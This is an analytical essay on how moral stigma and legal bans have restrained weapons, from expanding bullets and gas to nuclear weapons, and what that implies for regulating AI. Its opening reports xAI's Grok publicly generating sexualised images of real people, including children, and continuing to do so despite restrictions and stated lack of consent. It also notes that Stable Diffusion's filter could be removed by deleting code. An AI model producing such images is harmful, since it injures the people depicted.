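Some large developers had acted before any such ban existed. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and the makers of Stable Diffusion did the same for version 2.0. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI promoted a "spicy" mode for its chatbot, Grok, which also runs inside his social network, X.

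In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, and it did so publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

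On 5 January, a Commission spokesman said of the images, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," and called them disgusting. French ministers complained to prosecutors, and India's government demanded an explanation. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X* (2026) reports that Musk had answered earlier concerns with laughing emojis. X then limited its image tools to paying subscribers, which Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) describes as a response to political pressure. The company would still be making the images for users who paid.

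On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation. Two days later, after concerns among global regulators, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images despite the restrictions, even when users said that the people in them had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026).

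The main legal responses have had these results:

| Response | Position at last report | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X, opened 12 January 2026 | No provisional finding by mid-October | X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography; xAI restricted the separate Grok app |
| European Commission's investigation of X, opened January 2026 | Undecided in early December | None established |
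| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | In application since 2 December 2026 | Too early to tell |

Public outrage and the threat of legal action came at the same time, so it is difficult to say which made the company act. The timing gives some support to the legal threat, because condemnation in the first week led only to the paywall, and the wider restriction came after Ofcom opened a case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the possible penalties as a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, a court order blocking the site in Britain.

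The separate Grok app is better evidence that pressure can work without law. Ofcom couldn't investigate images made there because of gaps in Britain's Online Safety Act, but after talks with the regulator, xAI stopped people from using the app to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom reported that by October xAI had also blocked British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator. Stigma wasn't the only pressure here either, because Musk's companies had good reason to placate a regulator that was investigating X, and might have expected Parliament to close the gaps.

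Neither investigation had produced a penalty, so any legal pressure the company felt came from what regulators might do, and it may fade if they don't act. Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce its existing Digital Services Act before adding bans. The Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, yet none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less.

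EU legislators added a ban anyway, after reaching a deal on 7 May. It applies to systems whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool falls under the ban only if users can get such images from it predictably and repeatedly without significant technical changes, and the provider has failed to install reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output all count as safeguards. A line in the terms of service probably isn't enough on its own. The ban also covers people who use a system to make the forbidden images, but not those who produce one by accident.

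The ban is therefore a compromise between restricting uses and restricting capabilities. It condemns one use and makes the developer responsible for preventing it, but leaves the general tool on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the ban by saying that removing images after the harm is done is not nearly enough (*Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*). Anderljung and Hazell make the same argument for acting early in the misuse chain.

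Regulators still have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard or a significant technical change. Users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code, and it isn't obvious whether that change would count as significant. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, it also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made those requests under the Digital Services Act, the older law Vergnolle wants it to use.

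Deepfakes are an almost ideal example of a harm to address by restricting a use. Victims can recognise themselves and complain, and a journalist can show that a safeguard has failed by typing a request. Hardly anyone will defend the practice, and people who use image generators to make birthday cards lose nothing when a company blocks it. By contrast, when an AI helps someone develop a biological weapon, there may be no victim or public trace until an attack. The EU's approach could still work for biological weapons if regulators judged the safeguards before a model's release, but they would need expert testers and the power to keep the model off the market.

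## Does moral aversion hold when the forbidden weapon would help?

Almost nobody loses anything when nudification apps are banned, so the ban is an easy test of moral disapproval. Sceptics think stigma fails when the forbidden weapon would be useful. If people stop objecting to a weapon as soon as it would win a battle or save their own soldiers, its stigma prevents only uses that tempted nobody. The withdrawal of five governments from the Mine Ban Treaty seems to support this view, since they changed their minds once they thought they needed mines. Defenders of stigma reply that people consider some weapons wrong in themselves and will accept a worse military result to avoid using them.

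History is poor evidence on this point because no government fights the same war twice with different weapons. Survey researchers instead describe an invented war to many people and vary the details at random.

### Six weapons and one factory

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared six kinds of weapon in one experiment. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine Japan in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. In the scenario, the US military is considering a strike on a factory that builds weapons for enemy warships.

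They used a conjoint design, in which people judge whole packages whose features vary at random. Each proposed strike had four features:

- the target, a Chinese or a Russian factory;
- the weapon, which was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear;
- the chance of destroying the factory, either 65 or 95 per cent;
- the number of people killed, described as "some", "many" or "a massive amount".

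These features make 72 possible strikes. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then had to choose one from each pair. Because the features were assigned at random, the nuclear strikes described were, on average, no deadlier or more effective than the conventional ones. Any difference in their average ratings must therefore come from the word "nuclear" and whatever respondents associate with it.

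| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber | +0.06 |
| Conventional to cluster | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear | −0.91 |
| 65 to 95 per cent chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Some" deaths to "many" | −0.33 |
| "Some" deaths to "a massive amount" | −0.57 |

The gap between cyber and conventional weapons on this scale could be due to chance, but the rest of the ranking is clear. Switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval about five times as much as the better odds of success raised it.

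The forced choices gave a similar result. In 76 per cent of cases, respondents chose a non-nuclear strike with a 65 per cent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the researchers describe the non-nuclear strike as seven times more likely to fail, because its chance of failure is 35 per cent instead of 5. That is correct, but it makes the sacrifice sound larger than it was, since the non-nuclear strike would still succeed about two times in three.

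Respondents also gave up effectiveness to spare lives. They were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65 per cent chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95 per cent chance. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most and the type of weapon comes second. Respondents' stated reasons fit that order, since 71 per cent called casualties very important and 58 per cent said the same of the weapon. But the approval ratings fit it less well, because switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount".

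Effectiveness counted for less when the weapon was a condemned one, and this result bears most directly on the sceptics' argument. Better odds of success raised approval of a conventional strike by 0.27 points, but of a nuclear strike by only about 0.15 and of a biological strike by about 0.09. For chemical weapons, the difference from conventional weapons was too small to be sure of. Usefulness therefore still made people more willing to accept a nuclear strike, by roughly half as much as for a conventional one.

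Part of this may be because people who already strongly disapprove of a strike give it the lowest rating whatever its chances of success. Massive casualties also lowered approval less for nuclear strikes (0.30 points) than for conventional ones (0.72 points). Allison and colleagues suggest this is because respondents already expected a nuclear weapon to kill many people.

The experiment may not have fully separated the weapon from its consequences, because a respondent could read "some" deaths as a few dozen for a cyber attack and a few thousand for a nuclear one. The researchers chose vague words because exact death tolls can numb people, but this makes it unclear how much of the aversion to nuclear weapons is an aversion to the deaths people expect from them. This matters for the future of the norm, because more precise nuclear weapons might weaken an objection to mass killing but not an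 objection to anything nuclear. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) similarly finds that different explanations of nuclear restraint lead to very different expectations once the weapons are precise.

Fear of a counterattack explains the ranking less well. About 87 per cent of respondents expected a counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost exactly as many expected one after a chemical strike. They thought a biological strike was more likely to provoke a counterattack than a nuclear one, yet they disliked the nuclear strike more. But the survey had no question about how bad the counterattack would be, and a nuclear reply from Russia or China would be much worse than a conventional one.

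### When the bomb would save American soldiers

Earlier experiments found a much weaker taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely than conventional ones to destroy a critical target. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. This matches Sagan's account of why leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons.

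Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then designed a modern version of the choice that faced President Truman. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in which Iran attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president must either send troops to march on Tehran or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. The invasion would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, and the bomb would kill an estimated 100,000 Iranian civilians.

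Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent of those respondents preferred the nuclear strike. A separate group read that conventional bombing would also kill 100,000 people, and 67 per cent of them preferred it to the invasion. Because the death toll was identical, the 11-point gap is a rough measure of aversion to nuclear weapons as such. That aversion was too weak to turn the majority against the bomb.

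Raising the death toll made little difference to support for the strike. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60 per cent would have approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. Most supporters thought the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they hadn't overthrown their government. Women supported the strike at least as much as men.

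An ordinary opinion poll would have missed this. In another survey in 2015, only 46 per cent of Americans still said the atomic bombing of Japan was right, far fewer than in 1945. People judging a past war could disapprove of the bomb without giving anything up, whereas people who read the invented story knew who would die if they rejected it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies set respondents quite different problems.

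| | Sagan and Valentino | Allison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy** | Iran, without nuclear weapons | China or Russia, both nuclear-armed |
| **Alternative to the nuclear strike** | A ground invasion | A different strike, usually with another weapon |
| **Stated cost of refusing** | 20,000 American soldiers killed | A greater risk that a factory survives |
| **Stated deaths from the strike** | 100,000 or 2 million civilians | "Some", "many" or "a massive amount" |

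Whether the enemy has nuclear weapons matters because it could use them to retaliate. Allison and colleagues note that experiments with nuclear-armed adversaries have generally found less support for nuclear strikes. The range of alternatives probably matters too. Someone choosing between a nuclear strike and an invasion can avoid using the bomb only by choosing a terrible alternative, while the 2026 study offered respondents plenty of other ways to attack the factory.

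The most important difference is probably the consequence of refusing. Respondents who turned down the nuclear strike on the factory risked a military failure, but they weren't told that any American would die because of it. The two results are compatible if most people will accept a lower chance of success to avoid using a nuclear weapon but won't accept the deaths of 20,000 of their own soldiers.

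Questions asked before the choice can also change what people choose. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the Iran experiment with variations. More than 80 per cent of their respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, where Charli Carpenter teaches. Respondents who had to think about law and ethics before the question about bombing the city were much less likely to approve, whatever they knew about the law. Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. With a third author, they later argued in *Breaking Bad* that the design of survey experiments can nudge Americans towards approving war crimes.

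*Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews other experiments that fit this pattern. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear blast reduced support for nuclear use, much as campaigners against nuclear weapons in Oslo and Vienna had hoped. Surveys in Japan, South Korea and the United States found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

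Neither version of the Iran story is obviously more realistic. In an actual war, people would hear from lawyers and bishops, but also from soldiers' families and politicians demanding revenge. One prompt can sway so many people, which suggests that they do hold the norm but often don't think of it when they decide. If so, campaigners have to keep reminding them of it.

### Choices between two sacred things

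Psychologists have an explanation for why American lives might override a taboo when military advantage doesn't. People refuse to trade some values, called protected values, for money or convenience, and find the very suggestion offensive. A hospital manager who let a patient die to save money would cause outrage. But if the same manager had one donor liver and two dying patients, most people would sympathise with the manager whichever patient got it. The second choice has a protected value on both sides, so people find it tragic but not unthinkable.

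*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013, University of Central Florida) applies this research to weapons. A general may find poison gas abhorrent and also feel a duty not to waste soldiers' lives. Dolan argues that the abhorrence holds as long as gas offers only a military advantage, but that the general loses the emotional resistance to using it when refusing would break another moral rule, such as this duty.

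Dolan examines the case of General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, who proposed in 1945 to use chemical weapons against Japanese forces to limit American casualties. Dolan argues that a conflict between two norms made Marshall ready to break one of them, even though he accepted the norms of his profession. Whether a state then breaks the taboo may depend on how many other decision-makers, and how much of society, see the same conflict.

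The United States did not use gas against Japan, so Marshall's example shows that a taboo can stop restraining one leader without being broken. It is only one case, and the war ended before the planned invasion of Japan that would have tested everyone's restraint. Still, Dolan's argument explains the survey results better than the arguments of either the sceptics or the defenders of stigma. The taboo mostly held in the factory experiment, where breaking it offered better odds of success, but mostly gave way in the Iran experiment, where soldiers' lives were at stake.

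If Dolan is right, a stigma on dangerous AI should hold up fairly well against profit and convenience but poorly against claims that the technology will save lives or protect the nation. AI developers already make such claims. Dario Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which makes restraint look dangerous to free countries, and the promise of medical discoveries makes it look dangerous to patients. To answer these arguments, campaigners have to dispute that restraint is dangerous, not just repeat that the technology is shameful. Blagden did this when he told governments that giving up landmines would weaken their armies only slightly.

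### Does it help to call a weapon illegal?

Carpenter and Montgomery's prompt raised law and ethics together, so it can't show whether people respond more to "this is illegal" than to "this is immoral". People who knew the Geneva Conventions were less likely to approve of the attack on the city, but they may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about civilians to begin with. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell one random group that an attack is illegal, tell another that it is immoral, and compare both with a group that heard neither.

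There is reason to expect both legal prohibition and stigma to have some effect. Allison and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people consider breaking a law wrong in itself. They also cite an experiment by Abigail Post and Todd Sechser in which information about the immorality of nuclear weapons and the long record of not using them could temper strategic thinking.

The ranking of weapons gives indirect evidence that the law alone doesn't determine how much people object to a weapon. Americans were most averse to nuclear weapons, although the United States has joined no treaty that explicitly bans them. They were slightly less averse to chemical and biological weapons, which it has joined treaties against. Most states have banned cluster munitions, but respondents treated them more like conventional weapons than like weapons of mass destruction. Over two-thirds strongly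 supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but under a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. That helps explain why sending cluster munitions to Ukraine did the Biden administration so little political damage at home.

Allison and colleagues expect people to feel hardly any aversion to some weapons that are illegal in war, such as tear gas, which governments lawfully use against rioters, and expanding bullets, which American shops sell. People who see a product in ordinary use at home are unlikely to find it horrifying on a battlefield. A legal ban may therefore fail to make a familiar kind of AI shameful to use.

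Experimental results also differ on which weapons people find worst. In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) surveyed 2,350 American and British citizens and found more aversion to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though respondents knew nuclear weapons were more destructive. Allison and colleagues suspect that people associate gas with "rogue" states. If so, the stigma is partly a judgement about who uses a weapon. An AI capability might likewise become more stigmatised if the public associated it with criminals or dictators.

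### Precise weapons and weapons without blood

Allison and colleagues leave autonomous weapons to future research, but their results suggest that moral aversion would be harder to sustain against weapons that seem controllable. Respondents tolerated such weapons and objected most to those that kill indiscriminately. The researchers expect this trade-off between precision and acceptability to matter for conventional weapons that use AI to find targets. They also cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that precise weapons, including autonomous ones, may make it easier for people to detach themselves morally from killing.

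Manufacturers who present an autonomous weapon as more accurate than a frightened soldier therefore appeal to the same concern for civilians that turned respondents against nuclear and biological weapons. Opponents would do better to show that these weapons hit the wrong people, if they do, than to rely on the idea of a killer robot. Respondents reacted strongly to the words "nuclear" and "biological", but that reaction followed decades of campaigning and frightening images.

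Offensive cyber capability, one of the Global Call's six areas for red lines, attracts even less moral aversion. Americans liked cyber attacks at least as much as conventional strikes, probably because they imagine damaged computers rather than dead people. In their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the researchers say cyber weapons might acquire a reputation closer to that of cluster munitions if AI-enabled attacks caused large infrastructure failures or physical harm.

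A rival having the same technology could also affect opinion differently for AI than for nuclear weapons. Participants in the nuclear experiments judge whether to use a weapon, and an enemy with the same weapon gives them a reason to hold back. In an AI race, governments and companies must first decide whether to build the technology, and a rival's progress is more likely to be a reason to go ahead, as in the example of two developers.

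### From the public to officials

Ordinary people don't order nuclear strikes, so their aversion matters only if it affects those who do. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues tested this between October 2024 and January 2025 on 103 British members of parliament and on 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles. The participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after Iran had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops in missile strikes that included nerve agents. They could recommend a conventional response or a nuclear one with a better chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons. Some participants also saw poll results. A random half of this group read that 81 per cent of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and the other half read that 81 per cent opposed it.

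Among the American employees, 34 per cent were likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it and 57 per cent when the public supported it. The share rose from 26 to 42 per cent among British employees and from 19 to 35 per cent among members of parliament. The increase among members of parliament fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance because the sample was so small.

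This is evidence for the mechanism Tannenwald describes, in which leaders hold back because other people disapprove. It also means that officials can lose their restraint if the public loses its aversion. Public disapproval was only a partial restraint, since a third of the Americans would probably have advised using the bomb against the wishes of four-fifths of the public. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion had less influence, and its effect was statistically clear only among British employees.

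Foreign public opinion may restrain leaders less than they fear. Schwartz (2024) found Americans surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allied and partner countries, so an ally that used nuclear weapons might not lose American sympathy.

Most of this research comes from the United States. Allison and colleagues expect similar attitudes in several other countries, including Britain, India and Japan, because earlier surveys there gave similar results to American ones. They do not list China or Russia, although restraint by those governments matters as much as restraint by the US government. The 2026 sample also came from an online panel of volunteers, and the officials were mostly employees who will never brief a president.

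A questionnaire also cannot reproduce the fear and anger of a real war. Sagan and Valentino think their survey therefore underestimates support for the bomb, because people under attack would be angrier than survey respondents. Carpenter and Montgomery expect real events to lower support instead.

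## Have legal bans held where moral aversion was weak?

Survey experiments have not yet separated the effect of calling a weapon illegal from the effect of calling it immoral. The history of weapons bans is a rough substitute, because law and moral aversion have not always coincided. If armies are restrained mainly by moral aversion, we would expect them to ignore bans on weapons that shock few people. If they are restrained mainly by law, we would expect them to obey those bans too, and the clearest rules to last longest.

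### Two bans that lasted without much public disgust

An expanding bullet has a soft or hollow point that flattens inside the body and tears a wider wound. Such bullets were familiar long before governments banned them. Finabel (2026), which promotes cooperation between European armies, notes that until the mid-nineteenth century most bullets were soft lead, which tended to expand on impact. In the 1890s Britain began making expanding bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, for its colonial wars because its new rifles left small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker.

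The Hague Conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets in war, building on an 1868 agreement against exploding bullets. Some delegations also liked that the ban would deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 because it worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find the military ban on expanding bullets strange because police forces prefer them. The bullets are more likely to stop a gunman and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The conference that banned them also restricted gas shells and projectiles dropped from balloons, but Scharre and Lamberth conclude that, of the three, armies kept only expanding bullets off the battlefield. The United States never joined the ban and has used the bullets in hostage rescues and counterterrorism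 operations, but its forces generally do without them.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, thinks the ban on expanding bullets was fragile, because nobody enforced it and colonial powers argued that it covered only wars between European nations. Her criticism fits the early decades better than the later record. A conference paper, *Treaties or taboos?* (2025), describes a real taboo against these bullets that researchers have neglected. If it is right, the taboo applies only to war. The law is the most obvious source of that odd distinction, and this would support the campaigners who expect treaties to create stigma.

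Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them. Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of specialists in technology, medicine, psychology and law, and used their findings to persuade officials rather than trying to shame anyone. Doctors could not repair eyes damaged by the lasers, and sudden blindness was likely to cause severe depression. The Red Cross also compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

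In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and officials found the danger harder to dismiss. Human Rights Watch lobbied in Washington, and the Defense Department cancelled its own research and dropped its opposition to a ban. That October the members of the CCW adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus. A few months later, the same consensus requirement blocked a ban on landmines.

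The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these accidentally blind someone, and to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth say that many armies could build the banned lasers and none has fielded them, partly because the ban is so narrow. Quiet persuasion by experts can work, but in this case they had to persuade governments to give up very little.

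### Gas in two world wars

Gas had a much worse reputation. Armies fired 66 million gas shells in the First World War, and gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

All the major powers had poison gas when the Second World War began. Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, European armies did not use it in battle, although the German authorities murdered people with it in the Holocaust. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth think the Geneva Protocol helped by giving both sides an obvious line to observe. They think it mattered more that each side expected retaliation and had learned in the First World War that gas would not decide battles.

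Fear of retaliation can't explain every case in which gas went unused. Price and Tannenwald note in *The Culture of National Security* that the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops, even though it offered a military advantage and Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. No one used it in the Korean War either, nor did the French in Algeria. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, writes that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. A general concern about suffering is unlikely to explain that preference, so the stigma on gas itself probably had some effect.

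### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections and a ban on possession. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. Trabucco attributes the success to the combination of law, inspection and taboo. Syria broke the ban anyway, often by attacking civilians who had no gas masks and could not retaliate.

Tear gas is a better test of whether the law works on its own. The Convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Russian drones drop gas grenades into Ukrainian trenches to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. In November 2024 the OPCW, which oversees the Convention, confirmed that samples from one trench contained CS, a common tear gas.

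Two years later a Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW assistance, connected that gas to Russian forces for the first time. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that the evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. By its own count, Ukraine has had 14,000 similar incidents during the war, 3,000 of which led to medical treatment. Its army often can't tell which chemical was used, and in one month of 2024 it identified the substance in only 15 of 323 cases. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

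Few of these attacks kill anyone directly. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025) reports three deaths from chemical exposure in more than 6,900 incidents over two years. Familiarity and low lethality probably make tear gas much less shocking than nerve agents, though the law forbids armies to use either. Ukraine had been reporting attacks for years by November 2026, when, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*, thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

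Russia may have gone further than tear gas. Tsybulska, in *Russia's chemical weapons may get out of control if we do nothing*, cites a 2024 US accusation that Russian forces used chloropicrin, which can cause fatal lung damage. She adds that by early 2026 only 54 of the 160 companies able to supply ingredients for such agents were under sanctions. If the accusation is correct, the stigma on lethal gas has restrained Russia less than the tear gas attacks alone suggest.

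Police openly use both expanding bullets and tear gas, but the law bans both in war. Armies have mostly obeyed the ban on expanding bullets, while the ban on tear gas appears to have failed in Ukraine. The most likely reason is that ordinary bullets do nearly the same job as expanding ones, but neither can force soldiers out of a trench as tear gas can.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

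The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, which people already regarded with horror. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Scharre and Lamberth report that the Soviet government was building its second generation of biological weapons as it joined. The huge, highly secret programme continued into the 1990s.

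A government with such a programme could stop it, admit to it or hide it. The stigma and the treaty made admission very damaging, but without inspections there was little risk in hiding the programme. Suppose that exposure would do 10 units of damage to a government's reputation and that the chance of exposure is 5 per cent. The expected damage from hiding is then only 0.5 units, so cheating is worthwhile if the military benefit is greater than that. The benefit may even increase when other countries comply, because a secret arsenal is more valuable when rivals have given theirs up.

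Secrecy then protected the programme from stigma, because voters, allies and foreign scientists couldn't condemn work they didn't know about. The Soviet government could also point to its treaty membership as evidence of good conduct. The treaty gave the government a strong reason to conceal work it might otherwise have admitted to, though it probably did not cause the programme, which had begun earlier.

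Inspections don't remove the temptation, as Syria's undeclared bombs show, but they raise the chance of exposure. If that chance were 50 per cent, the expected loss in the example would be 5 instead of 0.5. A stigmatised AI capability could likewise move into military laboratories or companies' unreleased models. Inspectors could find a data centre more easily than they could establish what its models were for.

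### Did clearer law produce more restraint?

Legro compares three kinds of warfare that people singled out as inhumane between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and gas. In 1939 governments wanted limits on all three, although they considered them militarily significant. Because the three were alike in these ways but the law on each was different, they are unusually good for comparison.

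The rules for submarines were the most exact. A 1936 protocol confirmed that a submarine had to warn a merchant ship before attacking and provide for the safety of the merchant crew. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German ships to obey these rules. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States, which had protested when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

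The law on bombing was much vaguer. A 1907 convention protected "undefended" towns, and governments never adopted the detailed rules that lawyers drafted in 1923. When war broke out, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany immediately bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences. Yet Germany and Britain tried to avoid deliberate attacks on each other's civilians until August 1940, when German bombers got lost and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz.

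Legal precision didn't predict which limits survived. The most detailed rules, those for submarines, collapsed first, and a vague promise about bombing lasted only months longer. The ban on gas, which was binding and simple but weakened by many reservations, held.

Accidents happened with all three kinds of warfare, but only some led to escalation. Legro argues that this is because armed services differ in how they believe wars should be fought. He rejects the usual explanations, which are the confusion of battle, each side's fear of a surprise attack, and a general military preference for the offensive. In his account, a service blames the enemy and stresses the advantages of escalating when an accident involves a method that suits its beliefs, and plays the incident down when the method doesn't. Britain's air force had built itself around long-range bombing, so it had every reason to treat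 the London raid as grounds for escalating.

A rule against an AI capability could likewise be most fragile in an army or company that had already reorganised its work around that capability.

Compliance was also impractical for submarines and bombers. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship lost its main protection, and the ship could ram it, shoot at it or radio its position. The submarine also had no room for the ship's crew. Bombing was so inaccurate that even a pilot who wanted to spare civilians often couldn't. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, recalls a joke among American bomber crews that they could hit any city, as long as it was big enough. Gas was easier to control because commanders could keep it in storage.

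### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain such differences with two criteria. The first is desirability, which weighs how horrible a weapon seems against its military value. They think military value usually counts for more. The second is feasibility, which depends on four conditions:

1. states share a clear idea of what they must not do;
2. they are able to comply;
3. they can find out whether others comply;
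4. the agreement needs few states to succeed.

The first condition is more about simplicity than legal detail. Scharre and Lamberth cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves them to guess how much, where and against whom. They find that total bans have generally lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The CCW's original restrictions on landmines and incendiary weapons did badly, as did the rules on submarines and bombing.

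That record is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict particular uses of AI without restricting the capability itself. But the ban on expanding bullets also restricts a use, and it has survived because soldiers and police officers can easily tell whether they are in a war. Rules on use may work when everyone can tell whether a use is banned. They are less promising for a chatbot, because its developer often can't tell whether a user is a student or a poisoner.

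Scharre and Lamberth also say that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. Their list of 44 attempts at arms control gives this only limited support. Thirty-seven were legally binding, including several of the worst failures. Six of the other seven had at least some success, such as the unwritten restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union on neutron bombs. But historians rarely record unwritten understandings that failed, so the list probably overstates how often informal restraint succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth do value treaties for settling what counts as a violation. If treaties do this, law helps, though more by coordinating states than by threatening them.

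### Comparing the cases

The usefulness and aversion ratings in this table are judgements about how people saw each weapon when the rule came under pressure.

| Rule | Usefulness | Moral aversion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expanding bullets:** 1899 ban on use in war | Modest advantage over ordinary bullets | Weak, at least outside war | Armies have mostly obeyed |
| **Blinding lasers:** 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind permanently | Modest, since dazzling remains lawful | Moderate, with little public campaigning | No army has fielded them |
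| **Gas:** 1925 ban on use | Some, but not decisive | Strong | European armies held back in the Second World War |
| **Lethal chemical weapons:** 1993 ban on possession and use, with inspections | Some, mainly against unprotected people | Strong | Most states have obeyed; Syria did not |
| **Tear gas in war:** forbidden by the same 1993 convention | High against trenches | Weak | Ukraine reports 14,000 Russian attacks, which Russia denies |
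| **Biological weapons:** 1972 ban on development and stockpiling, without inspections | Disputed | Strong | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
| **Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning:** 1936 protocol | High | Strong | Restraint collapsed within weeks |
| **Bombing of cities:** 1907 convention and 1939 promises | High, in the view of air forces | Strong | Restraint collapsed in 1940 |

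The table shows that bans can last without strong moral aversion, as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have. It also shows that strong aversion is not enough, even when backed by law, because it did not protect merchant sailors or the people of London and Berlin.

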